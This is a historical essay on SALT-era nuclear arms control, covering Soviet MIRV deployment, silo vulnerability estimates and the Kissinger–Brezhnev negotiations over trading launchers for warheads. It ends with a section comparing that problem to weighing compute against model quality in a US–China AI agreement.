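The loophole greatly increased the number of warheads the Soviets could deploy. They eventually deployed 360 SS-19s, according to the later edition of the compilation, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). At six warheads each, these missiles carried 2,160 warheads, slightly more than the entire American ICBM force carried. The same silos could have held at most 360 single-warhead SS-11s. The smaller SS-17, which carried four warheads, suggests that the Soviets could still have deployed some MIRVs under a strict limit on volume, but they would have needed more missiles to carry the same number of warheads.

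### Warheads year by year

The table gives the number of warheads at the end of each year. The American figures and the first Soviet column come from Norris and Cochran's 1990 edition, and the Soviet totals from their 1997 edition. The column headed "Soviet records" multiplies the number of missiles of each type in Podvig's table by the number of warheads each carried. It omits the oldest Soviet missiles and is accurate to within about a hundred warheads. All the columns count a cluster of warheads as one if the warheads cannot be aimed separately.

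| Year | US, ICBMs | Soviet, ICBMs (US estimates) | Soviet, ICBMs (Soviet records) | US, all strategic weapons | Soviet, all strategic weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,644 | 1,547 | – | 7,873 | 2,550 |
| 1973 | 1,844 | 1,587 | – | 9,156 | 2,681 |
| 1974 | 1,944 | 1,587 | – | 9,587 | 2,843 |
| 1975 | 2,144 | 1,917 | 1,700 | 10,090 | 3,565 |
| 1976 | 2,144 | 2,099 | 2,500 | 10,682 | 4,005 |
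| 1977 | 2,144 | 2,363 | 3,200 | 10,810 | 4,518 |
| 1978 | 2,144 | 3,218 | 3,600 | 11,031 | 5,517 |
| 1979 | 2,144 | 4,186 | 4,400 | 10,800 | 6,700 |
| 1980 | 2,144 | – | 5,500 | 10,608 | 7,488 |
| 1981 | 2,144 | – | 5,500 | 10,688 | 8,142 |
| 1982 | 2,139 | – | 5,800 | 10,515 | 8,716 |
| 1983 | 2,130 | – | 5,900 | 10,802 | 9,242 |
| 1984 | 2,120 | – | 6,000 | 11,500 | 9,553 |
| 1985 | 2,110 | – | 6,100 | 11,974 | 9,997 |

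The American totals are higher than Haig's and the Pentagon's mainly because Norris and Cochran assign more bombs to each bomber. They think the Pentagon deliberately published low figures.

The American lead on land was brief. The Soviets had more ICBM warheads than the United States at the end of 1971, fell behind in 1972 as the Minuteman III program advanced, and were ahead again by 1977. Soviet records suggest that the Soviets retook the lead in 1976. An official tally that the two governments signed in June 1979, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), lists 576 Soviet ICBM launchers with MIRVs and 550 American ones. The United States still led at sea, with 496 MIRV launchers to the Soviet Union's 128.

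If land- and sea-based missiles are counted together, as in the 1972 agreement, the American lead in warheads outlasted the agreement. At the end of 1977 the United States had 6,976 warheads on its missiles. The Soviets would have needed an average of 2.9 warheads per launcher to match that, but they had between 1.5 and 1.9, depending on which ICBM count is right. In 1979 they reached 2.5, the break-even figure from Haig's letter, but by then the United States had about 1,300 more missile warheads than Haig's total.

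The Soviets probably took the lead in missile warheads in 1981, when they had about 7,600 and the Americans had about 7,100. The Soviet figure assumes that their bombers still carried some 570 weapons, as they had in the 1970s. The American lead therefore lasted through the five years of the agreement and for about three more. A new American missile, the Trident I, entered service on older submarines in October 1979, while the lead still held, but the new submarine did not make its first patrol until October 1982, shortly after the lead had probably ended.

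The United States could have stayed ahead longer. In briefing notes from May 1972, Kissinger's staff wrote that if the Soviets deployed many MIRVs, a first step would be to add warheads to the single-warhead Minutemen. The Soviets did deploy many, but the Air Force left 450 Minutemen with one warhead each until it took them off alert in 1991. The number of American ICBM warheads did not rise between 1975 and 1985.

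With bombers included, the Soviets still had fewer weapons at the end of 1989. Norris and Cochran put the totals at 12,477 American and 11,540 Soviet. But the American lead had shrunk from three to one in 1972 to about six to five by 1985. Jackson had been right that the Soviets would multiply their warheads and that their larger missiles would put them ahead on land.

### How to calculate the threat to a silo

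American officials worried more about Soviet warheads on land-based missiles than about the total number of warheads. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one missile in its silo, so an attacker without MIRVs uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. With MIRVs, an attacker can use far fewer. Aiming two warheads at each of 1,054 American silos takes 2,108 warheads, which fit on 211 missiles with ten warheads each. By the late 1970s, according to Podvig, Americans often assumed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400 missiles.

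James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, took this danger seriously and did not think a lead in warheads answered it. In August 1974 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and throw-weight, according to the Defense Department's history. His example was Poseidon, whose small warheads could not destroy a Soviet silo. The United States eventually had nearly 5,000 warheads of this kind, so the total was a poor measure of which side could attack the other's missiles.

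Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on its explosive yield, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. Engineers rate a silo's strength, or hardness, by the blast pressure it can withstand in pounds per square inch (psi). They measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A common approximation first gives the distance within which an explosion will destroy the silo:

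lethal radius in meters ≈ 4,740 × (yield in megatons ÷ hardness in psi)^(1/3)

The chance that a working warhead lands within that distance is then

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²).

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the target is one half, because half of the warheads land within the CEP. Accuracy matters more than yield because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield. Halving the CEP therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

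The improved SS-18, which the Soviets began to deploy in 1979, carried ten warheads of half a megaton each. Against a Minuteman silo that could withstand 1,500 psi, each warhead had a lethal radius of 4,740 × (0.5 ÷ 1,500)^(1/3), or about 330 meters. American intelligence put the missile's CEP at 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners put it at about 370. The table also includes the original SS-19, which had smaller warheads and a CEP of 650 meters. The table's calculations use Podvig's assumptions that 85 percent of the warheads work and that the first explosion does not disable the second warhead.

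| Missile and source of its CEP | CEP | One working warhead | One warhead, allowing for failures | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved SS-18, lowest American estimate | 220 m | 79% | 67% | 89% |
| Improved SS-18, highest American estimate | 280 m | 62% | 53% | 77% |
| Improved SS-18, Soviet records | 370 m | 42% | 36% | 59% |
| Original SS-19, Soviet records | 650 m | 14% | 12% | 23% |

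The first two results are close to what American intelligence told the government. An estimate from early 1982 gave the Soviets a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo with two warheads, and that chance was expected to rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. The same missiles would leave about 400 of 1,000 Minutemen intact, instead of 110 to 230, if the Soviet figure for their accuracy is used.

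### What the Soviet records show

Podvig's figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. They include flight-test results, production plans and the hardness of silos. The Soviets did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1988. Even the figure of 370 meters may overstate Soviet accuracy, because it comes from test flights of about 6,300 kilometers, while the distance to American missile fields was 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers.

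Earlier American estimates had been closer. In 1974 analysts put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVs at about 470 meters, when the Soviet figure was 650 to 700, and did not expect great improvement until the early 1980s. In 1976 the government asked a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, for a second opinion. The panel thought the official estimates understated Soviet accuracy, and later estimates lowered the CEP to about 400 meters. In 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of all three missiles. American analysts apparently took these for the much more accurate missiles they had not expected for several more years. A CIA paper from the start of the 1980s described the newest Soviet weapons as more accurate than American ones. In 1985 American intelligence revised its figure for the SS-19 from about 220 meters to about 390, which is in line with Soviet records.

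The CIA's 1976 review had already found that earlier estimates expected accurate Soviet warheads too soon but underestimated throw-weight and the number of warheads. Those who feared for Minuteman were right about everything that satellites and flight tests could show fairly directly, but they were wrong about accuracy, which mattered most to the calculation.

Podvig concludes that the Soviets could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. This is clearly right for the 1970s but a little too strong for the 1980s. By 1983 the Soviets had 278 of the improved SS-18s, enough to aim two warheads at every American silo, and his own figures imply that such an attack would have destroyed a little over half the silos. He also finds that in 1991 the Soviets barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier, which was enough to destroy well over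 half the silos. He is still right that the danger came about a decade later than Americans thought, when the Soviet Union was about to dissolve.

He also argues that the Soviets never wanted to be able to strike first and win. In the late 1960s, Soviet officials fought what insiders called a "small civil war" over strategy. One side wanted to keep many cheap missiles in weak silos, which would be useful mainly if the Soviets fired first. The side that won wanted missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Multiple warheads suited that plan, because a country that expects to lose most of its missiles will want each surviving missile to carry as many warheads as possible.

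Soviet spending fits this account. The Soviets tested electronics against radiation, designed missiles to launch within minutes of a nearby nuclear explosion, and worked on mobile launchers. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. They had planned since about 1970 for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads and had about 6,100 in 1985. American projections from 1974 went as high as 14,000.

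This is good evidence, but it is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Weapons that can survive an attack are also useful to a country that plans to strike first and expects some retaliation. The Soviets were still improving the accuracy of their missiles, and resumed work on guided warheads in 1984. The CIA's 1976 review concluded that Moscow took a "highly competitive" view of the strategic relationship and used arms control mainly to hold back American programs. Podvig attributes the buildup mostly to the momentum of the Soviet arms industry, which nobody was in a position to stop, and he does not describe the buildup as benign.

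American officials could not read Kataev's papers, so it was reasonable for them to allow for a worse case. But some had doubts at the time. In October 1972 Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, calculated that firing every SS-9 of the most common type at the Minuteman force would destroy only 13 to 16 percent of it. That year the Joint Chiefs thought such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A CIA paper in 1973 reported good evidence that the Soviets did not consider a sudden first strike workable.

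### Whether the loss changed what the forces could do

Even if the alarming estimates had been right and the Soviets could have destroyed nine-tenths of the Minuteman force, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers. At the end of 1980 it had about 4,900 warheads on submarines, and Norris and Cochran estimate that it normally kept at least 60 percent of its available submarines at sea. In its 1976 review, the CIA rated the Soviet ability to find those submarines as very low. About 30 percent of the bombers were ready to take off within 15 minutes. Podvig cites a 1980 intelligence estimate that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value without the ICBMs.

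Those who warned of a "window of vulnerability" knew this. They meant the period from the early 1980s, when they expected the Soviets to be able to destroy American silos, until the middle or end of the decade, when new American missiles would arrive. They relied on Van Cleave's 1972 argument that a president left with weapons useful mainly against cities would not dare to use them. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, quantified the argument in 1976 by comparing the throw-weight each side would have left after a first exchange. American intelligence used similar measures until 1981.

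Those measures depended on Soviet silos as well as American ones. American analysts thought some Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 psi, and some estimates went as high as 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, none could withstand more than 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. In 1979 the Soviets expected about 300 of their ICBMs to survive an American attack, 40 percent fewer than American intelligence thought. They would have had much less in reserve to coerce a president than Nitze's argument required.

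The argument also required Soviet leaders to risk their country on how one person would react, with thousands of American warheads still at sea, and on an attack that no one had ever rehearsed at full scale. After losing its lead in ICBM warheads, the United States could still retaliate, and the Soviets had no dependable way to disarm it. The Soviets had also been able to deter an American attack without MIRVs. In 1973, before they had deployed any, the CIA called their threat of retaliation "thoroughly credible".

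Schlesinger and others wanted the president to have options other than surrender or all-out war, and Minuteman was the weapon best suited to small, quick strikes on military targets. A Soviet attack on the Minuteman force could have reduced those options even if it left American submarines untouched. But going by Soviet accuracy figures, several hundred Minuteman missiles would have survived even in the mid-1980s.

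The perceived vulnerability helped to justify the new ten-warhead MX ICBM, the more accurate Trident II submarine missile, and eventually President Reagan's plan for missile defenses. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, who had been Kissinger's deputy, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which had been thought too vulnerable to rely on, and by the end of 1988 the Air Force had 50 of them there.

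## Whether launchers could be traded for warheads

The second round of talks, SALT II, opened in Geneva in November 1972 to replace the Interim Agreement, which was due to expire in October 1977. American officials had told Congress that a lead in warheads made up for having fewer launchers, but the 1972 agreement did not include this trade-off. A lasting version would have to state in writing that the Soviets could have more launchers and the Americans more MIRVs. Kissinger tried to negotiate such an agreement until the summer of 1974, but that November the two governments settled on equal limits for both.

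### The offer of May 1973

In May 1973, before the Soviets had tested a MIRV, Nixon instructed the delegation to seek a freeze on MIRVs for land-based missiles. According to the Defense Department's history, neither side could have tested, produced or deployed new ones, and only designs that had flown before July 1, 1973, could have gone into service. This would have left the United States with its 350 MIRVed Minutemen and the Soviet Union with none. Both could still have put MIRVs on submarine missiles, where the United States was also well ahead. In a memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger described a version that would have let the Soviets keep more delivery vehicles in total to make up for the American lead in MIRVs.

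Kissinger did not expect to get this much, and thought the best he could probably get was a ban on MIRVs for heavy missiles and equal numbers of MIRVed light ones. A few months later his aides Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt noted that every option Washington was considering would let the United States finish its planned Minuteman and Poseidon programs, while the Soviets would have to stop at least one new missile.

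The Pentagon disliked the offer for a different reason. William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, and Admiral Moorer of the Joint Chiefs wanted the Soviets to accept equal totals of missiles and bombers before any freeze on MIRVs. Moorer wrote that equal totals, even at the Soviet level of about 2,500, mattered much more than an agreement that gave the Soviets more launchers. Kissinger complained to Nixon that he had "a massive problem with the Chiefs and Clements".

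The Soviets never formally rejected the offer, but they made no substantive counterproposal all summer. In August the Americans confirmed that the Soviets had successfully tested a MIRV, which ruled out a freeze at zero. On October 9 the Soviets proposed limiting MIRVs to an agreed share of each side's missiles. They also wanted to ban nuclear missiles carried by bombers and new submarine missiles, which would have stopped Trident. As in 1970, each government had proposed banning weapons that the other was about to build.

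### The price of 650 launchers

Kissinger went to Moscow in March 1974 with a proposal that covered only land-based missiles. The United States could put MIRVs on 500 Minutemen, and the Soviets could put them on 300 SS-19s or a smaller mix of SS-19s and heavy SS-18s, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's record. Each side would have about 1,500 warheads on these missiles. Three warheads on each Minuteman or five on each SS-19 would give that total, although the SS-19 eventually carried six.

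Brezhnev suggested a simpler deal in which the two governments would extend the unequal launcher limits of 1972 until 1980, and each could put MIRVs on 1,000 missiles, on land or at sea. Kissinger objected that the United States might already have completed 80 percent of its program, so it would have to stop for five years while the Soviets caught up. He added that extending the 1972 terms as they stood "would strengthen Senator Jackson". Gromyko answered that the Americans had already secured their advantage.

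Kissinger then proposed 1,000 American MIRVed missiles to 600 Soviet. On March 27 Brezhnev countered with 1,100 to 1,000, which he called his last word. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he pointed out that the Americans could then put MIRVs on 64 percent of their missiles and the Soviets on only 42 percent of theirs. Those percentages are correct for forces of 1,710 and 2,358 missiles. Brezhnev also wanted credit for the 210 old land-based missiles that the Soviets had to scrap to make room for submarine missiles. Kissinger thought the Soviets deserved none, because those missiles could not have carried multiple warheads.

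At the summit in the Crimea that June, Kissinger offered limits of 1,150 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 750 for the Soviet Union, with no MIRVs on heavy missiles. Under all these proposals the Soviets would have kept their Interim Agreement lead of about 650 launchers. Dividing that lead by the American lead in MIRVed missiles gives the number of launchers each side was treating as equal to one MIRVed missile.

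| Proposal in 1974 | American MIRVed missiles | Soviet MIRVed missiles | American lead | Extra Soviet launchers per missile of American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, March | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1.6 |
| Soviet, March, first figure | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Soviet, March, last figure | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 | 6.5 |
| American, June | 1,150 | 750 | 400 | 1.6 |

The two sides accepted the same kind of trade and disagreed about the price by a factor of four.

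Brezhnev and Kissinger also disagreed about how many warheads each side would have under the June offer. Brezhnev calculated that the Americans would have 8,500 and the Soviets 4,500, a difference of 4,000. Kissinger told him to add the 1,630 Soviet missiles that would still have single warheads, which brought the Soviet total to about 6,100. But Kissinger did not add the 560 or so American missiles without MIRVs. Brezhnev's figure for the Americans was probably also too high, because he believed that a Poseidon missile carried 12 warheads. Kissinger had told him in March that it carried ten. If the American force consisted of 550 Minutemen with three warheads each and 600 submarine missiles with ten each, it would have had 7,650 warheads on MIRVed missiles and about 8,200 in all. The American lead would then have been about 2,100 warheads, roughly half of what Brezhnev calculated.

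According to the Office of the Historian's record, Brezhnev then insisted that Soviet missiles carried three warheads each, although his figure of 4,500 warheads for 750 missiles works out to six each.

Kissinger preferred to count the MIRVed missiles each side would add. The United States would have 1,050 by the following year, so the offer allowed it only 100 more by the end of the decade, while the Soviets could add all 750 of theirs, 650 more than the Americans. Brezhnev counted the totals each side would end up with, 1,150 American missiles to 750 Soviet, which put the Americans 400 ahead. He said that if this was the final American offer, there was no basis for an agreement.

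### Why nobody could set an exchange rate

Kissinger told reporters on November 24, 1974, that anyone trying to calculate how large a lead in warheads made up for a given lead in launchers got into "an area of very great complexity" (White House, *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger*, 1974).

There was no agreed rate for trading launchers for warheads. Only the two general staffs could judge what a launcher was worth, and each thought the other side had the more valuable weapons. Kissinger had told Brezhnev in March that Soviet officers stressed the number of American warheads, while American officers stressed the weight of Soviet ones.

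The 1972 agreement did not help settle whether launchers could be traded for warheads, because nobody had established what the extra Soviet launchers were meant to offset. In June 1974 Kissinger told the Soviets that American bases abroad were one reason they had been allowed more submarines. On October 25 Brezhnev said the Americans had given him more launchers because the United States had MIRVs, and the next day he said one reason was the American lead in bombers. Kissinger told him both statements were correct. Without an agreed reason for the extra launchers, nobody could say whether new Soviet MIRVs upset the balance struck in 1972.

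The length of the agreement was another problem. The talks that summer were about extending the 1972 limits for two or three years, to 1979 or 1980. The Soviet MIRV program would reach its full size in 1978 or 1979, and Trident and the B-1 bomber would enter service after 1979. The agreement would lapse when each side had most reason to worry about the other's new weapons, and both would spend its whole term preparing for what Kissinger called "the break-out period". In 1972 his staff had presented much the same timing to Congress as an advantage, and Dobrynin had complained that the new American submarine was suspiciously well timed. By 1974, with Soviet MIRVs on the way, the Americans had reason to dislike the timing too.

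Kissinger's solution was a ten-year agreement, but that made an unequal trade even harder. He said that a deployment cycle usually took about five years, so a ten-year agreement had to allow for two. Terms set in 1974 would have had to stay fair for missiles that engineers had not yet designed. He also thought that either side could bear an inequality more easily for five years than for ten, and he wanted a base from which both could later make cuts.

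### Schlesinger's objection

At breakfast on August 30, 1974, Kissinger asked Schlesinger whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in return for more MIRVed launchers of its own. Schlesinger dismissed the idea because he thought no number of small Poseidon warheads could offset the Soviet lead in throw-weight.

He wanted what he called "essential equivalence", which meant roughly equal throw-weight as well as equal numbers. In the winter of 1973–74, officials had worked on a version that would have limited the combined throw-weight of each side's MIRVed ICBMs to 1.3 million pounds. The planned force of 550 Minuteman IIIs would have had that much, or about 2,400 pounds per missile. Kissinger defined a heavy missile as one with a throw-weight of 10,000 to 15,000 pounds, so the Soviets would have reached the limit with 87 to 130 MIRVed heavy missiles and no other MIRVed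 ICBMs.

One SS-18 equaled one Minuteman III if negotiators counted launchers, nearly three if they counted warheads (the SS-18 carried eight and the Minuteman III three), and four to six if they measured throw-weight.

Kissinger doubted this mattered as much as Schlesinger thought. Early in 1973 he had asked his colleagues what difference it made if ICBMs were vulnerable, so long as bombers and submarines could survive. The two also disagreed about how to get Soviet concessions. Schlesinger wanted to threaten a large American buildup, but Kissinger wasn't sure Moscow would believe the threat, because he expected Congress to cut the defense budget.

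Using throw-weight did not make the bargaining any easier. The Pentagon's preferred plan would have limited each side to 1,700 delivery vehicles. The Soviets would have had to give up several hundred launchers and the SS-18, while the United States would have retired some older weapons and gone ahead with its planned programs. The Soviets' largest lead was in throw-weight, so they had as little reason to accept equality in it as the Americans had to accept equality in warheads.

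### Brezhnev's 200 extra launchers

Nixon resigned in August 1974, and in October Kissinger returned to Moscow on behalf of Gerald Ford. He brought a ten-year proposal with equal numerical limits. Each side could have up to 2,350 missiles and bombers by 1982 and 2,200 a year or two later, and up to 1,300 of its missiles could carry MIRVs. It also barred the Soviets from putting MIRVs on heavy missiles and the Americans from putting long-range missiles on heavy bombers. The reports that Scowcroft (1974) passed to Ford, and the meeting records filed with them, show how the Soviets responded.

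On the morning of October 25 Brezhnev proposed 2,400 delivery vehicles for the Soviet Union and 2,000 for the United States. Kissinger said he did not think Ford would be pleased that he had obtained this "on the first attempt". That evening he told Gromyko that a difference of 400 was out of the question, and that the United States could agree to unequal totals only if something else was unequal too, for example MIRVs. He complained that in the Crimea the Soviets had been willing to trade a difference in MIRVs for a difference in launchers, and now they wanted the launchers without giving up anything in MIRVs.

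Gromyko thought the extra Soviet launchers compensated for British and French submarines, American bases near Soviet territory, and the threat from China, and he said that even 400 was not enough. Kissinger replied that one Trident submarine would carry twice as many warheads as the British and French forces combined.

To get around the problem, Kissinger then suggested that the agreement could give both sides the same ceiling and the United States could promise not to build above 2,200. He compared this to 1972, when Nixon had assured Brezhnev that he had no plans to build the three extra submarines the Protocol allowed. Gromyko asked whether such a promise would be legally valid, and Kissinger said that it would and that they would find a formula. But the two sides still disagreed sharply on MIRVs for the SS-18, which Brezhnev refused to give up. Kissinger reported to Ford that night that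 he saw little prospect of progress.

The next afternoon Brezhnev received him privately, playing with a model cannon that eventually went off. He complained that they were bargaining over 20, 100 or 200 rockets. "What are 100 rockets when we have thousands?" he asked, and Kissinger said he agreed. That evening, according to a White House memorandum of conversation in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Brezhnev made a new offer from memory:

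- The Soviet Union could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles.
- The United States would in practice have 2,200, and the two totals would be equal by the end of 1985.
- Each side could put MIRVs on 1,320 missiles.
- Each could build ten new missile submarines, of the Trident class for the United States and the Typhoon class for the Soviet Union.

This was close to what Kissinger had suggested the night before. Brezhnev said he needed the higher number only to avoid scrapping land-based missiles. There would be "factual equality", he said, even if the Soviets appeared to have more on paper. He then weakened this claim by saying that the American figure of 2,200 already included British and French missiles. Kissinger asked by what theory the Soviets could claim an advantage of 200 and also deduct the British force.

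The 200 launchers would have made very little military difference. Both sides had the same limit on MIRVed missiles, so any extra Soviet missiles would have carried one warhead each, adding 200 warheads to the Soviet force when the United States had more than 9,500. Kissinger objected because, as he had told Gromyko, unequal totals without compensation were politically impossible for Washington. He now asked Brezhnev to keep the offer out of ordinary government channels until Ford and Brezhnev met. "Otherwise, we will have Senator Jackson," he said, and Jackson would hold hearings.

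Washington replied about a week before the Vladivostok summit. When Ford and Brezhnev met there on November 23, Brezhnev and Gromyko complained that the American position had stiffened. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Ford conceded that this was perhaps true of "the last 200 missiles" and attributed the change to what he needed politically to reach an agreement. By the next day the Soviets had given up the 200.

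### The Vladivostok terms

Each side could have a combined total of up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of the launchers could be MIRVed. The leaders left these figures out of their joint statement because Ford wanted to brief Congress first. The 1972 limits would stay in force until October 1977, and the new ones would run until the end of 1985. *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) leaves the details to the delegations, which were to meet again in Geneva in January 1975.

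The Soviets dropped their demand for compensation for forward-based systems. Kissinger told reporters that the terms met the critics' point about unequal numbers. He said that unequal numbers had been acceptable for five years but not for the 15 years that the two agreements would cover together.

The agreement allowed both sides the same number of MIRVed missiles, but that did not mean equal numbers of warheads, as Kissinger acknowledged. Its only limit on throw-weight was the old one on heavy missiles. The Soviets kept those missiles, without the ban on MIRVing them that Kissinger had asked for in October. He estimated that their throw-weight would let the Soviets multiply their warheads after 1981 or 1982. The United States had won a dispute over 200 single-warhead missiles and lost a more important one over some 300 missiles that could each carry eight or more warheads. There is no sign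 that anyone traded one outcome for the other.

The United States also made little use of its right to equal totals. The tally that the two governments signed in June 1979 listed about 2,280 American delivery vehicles, including bombers in storage, and about 2,500 Soviet ones, a slightly larger gap than the one Ford had refused to accept in a written agreement.

A limit on MIRVed missiles also needed a rule for deciding which missiles were MIRVed. Kissinger had explained to Brezhnev in March that nobody could count the warheads on a deployed missile from outside, so once the Soviets had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, the Americans would have to assume that every missile of that type had them. The same would apply to Poseidon, because the Soviets would laugh if the Americans told them that some Poseidon submarines had no MIRVs.

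Brezhnev disliked the idea. He said his military might put MIRVs on only half the missiles of a given type and keep the rest for use against another potential opponent, evidently China. He was willing to consider telling the Americans how many MIRVs he had put on submarines, but Kissinger could not take his word for it. At Vladivostok, Kissinger still described identifying MIRVed missiles as a problem for the negotiators. The SALT II treaty eventually adopted the rule Kissinger had outlined. The rule overstated the size of a force that mixed MIRVs and single warheads, but neither government had to trust the other or admit inspectors.

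### Equality in later treaties

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty kept the equal total of 2,400, which was to fall to 2,250, and set lower limits, also equal, on several kinds of MIRVed weapons. It also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry. It still allowed the Soviets about 300 heavy missiles and the United States none. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both countries largely kept to its limits for several years.

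Later agreements counted warheads as well as launchers. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and limited each side to 6,000 warheads. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Negotiators no longer had to decide how many launchers a warhead was worth, because each side had the same limit on both. New START expired in February 2026.

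### How much Jackson's amendment mattered

The Senate had asked for equality in September 1972, when it passed Jackson's amendment, and the instructions that Nixon approved for SALT II that November called for equal numbers of ICBMs. Laird and the Joint Chiefs wanted equal totals for their own reasons, so Jackson was not responsible for everything that followed. Nor did his amendment stop Kissinger from offering unequal totals, which he was still doing in June 1974, almost two years after it passed.

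The attempt to trade launchers for warheads failed because Brezhnev would accept an American lead of only 100 MIRVed missiles, and Kissinger wanted 400. Pressure from Senator Jackson probably explains part of the gap, since Kissinger needed a lead large enough to defend in the Senate. With less pressure at home, Kissinger might have settled for something like 1,100 American MIRVed missiles to 900 Soviet ones and extended the 1972 launcher limits to 1980.

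Such an agreement would have been short-lived, however, expiring at about the time the Soviets overtook the United States in missile warheads. The Americans would then have had no warhead lead to trade for the Soviet launchers. They would have had to ask for equal numbers from a weaker position or accept being behind in both launchers and warheads.

Jackson's influence is clearest in October and November 1974. By then the two sides had agreed on nearly equal numbers of MIRVed missiles, so they no longer had to settle how many launchers would offset a lead in warheads. Ford could have accepted the 200 extra Soviet launchers with almost no military disadvantage, and the main reason not to was the reaction he expected at home. Even without Jackson's amendment, the difficulty of weighing warheads against launchers would probably have ended the trade by about 1980. Jackson helped end it several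 years earlier, and he was probably the main reason the totals at Vladivostok were exactly equal.

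## Whether better AI could offset a rival's larger numbers

If one country had better models and the other had more computing power, negotiators of an AI agreement could have to weigh quality against numbers, a problem Kissinger and Brezhnev failed to solve.

Few people who write about AI agreements draw on SALT. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites SALT I as an agreement with complicated rules that each side checked through its own intelligence gathering, but it does not draw on the treaty's unequal limits. Other writers take their lessons from START, the ABM Treaty or the test-ban talks of the 1960s. The comparison between the 1972 launcher limits and AI is therefore an inference from the history, and the calculations based on it are illustrations.

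### What would stand in for launchers and warheads

The closest thing to a missile launcher in AI is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. It comes from thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and a large data center is hard to hide. For *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the site can supply its computers with 170 megawatts and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons.

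Estimating the second figure requires knowing which chips Huawei installed. Cooling equipment shows roughly how much electricity a building uses, but a weaker chip does less computing with the same electricity. Unlike silos, chips can also be moved, so inspectors would have to track them from the factory.

In AI, the counterpart of a MIRV is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better algorithms produce a better model on the same chips, much as Minuteman III put three warheads in a silo that had held one. Neither improvement is visible from outside, so satellite images cannot show whether a training run is efficient. Outsiders can test a finished model only if the developer gives them access.

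### Who leads in chips, power and models

In 1972 each side was ahead in something, but in late 2026 the United States is ahead in almost everything an AI agreement might count. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

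The Chinese figures are less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because information about China's computing infrastructure is limited. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. These figures leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally permit. Negotiators would have to decide which country's total should include those chips, a question similar to the one raised by the Soviet claim that British and French submarines should count as American.

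The size of the American lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent in April 2026, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but gets about 11 percent, because it measures chips by the electricity they use. If both figures are right, Chinese companies get about half the world average of computing per watt.

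China's best prospect of catching up is in electricity. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* says the United States leads in power for data centers, but argues that China's energy base and centralized planning may put it in a better position later.

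America's lead in AI models is narrower than its lead in chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the model lead at around seven months. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more.

### How China could end up with the larger number

The United States leads in both compute and models, so it does not yet have to accept less of one in return for an advantage in the other. China could still have the larger number under an agreement, depending on what was counted. Suppose the agreement allowed both countries the same amount of computing. If China got half as much computing per watt, it would need about twice the electricity, and it would need more chips too. A senator who compared megawatts would see the United States accepting half of what China had,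 even though the two countries would be equal in computing, which is what mattered.

An agreement might also restrain the leader more than the follower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, includes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments settle on a mostly one-way agreement, under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, because China has little compute to monitor.

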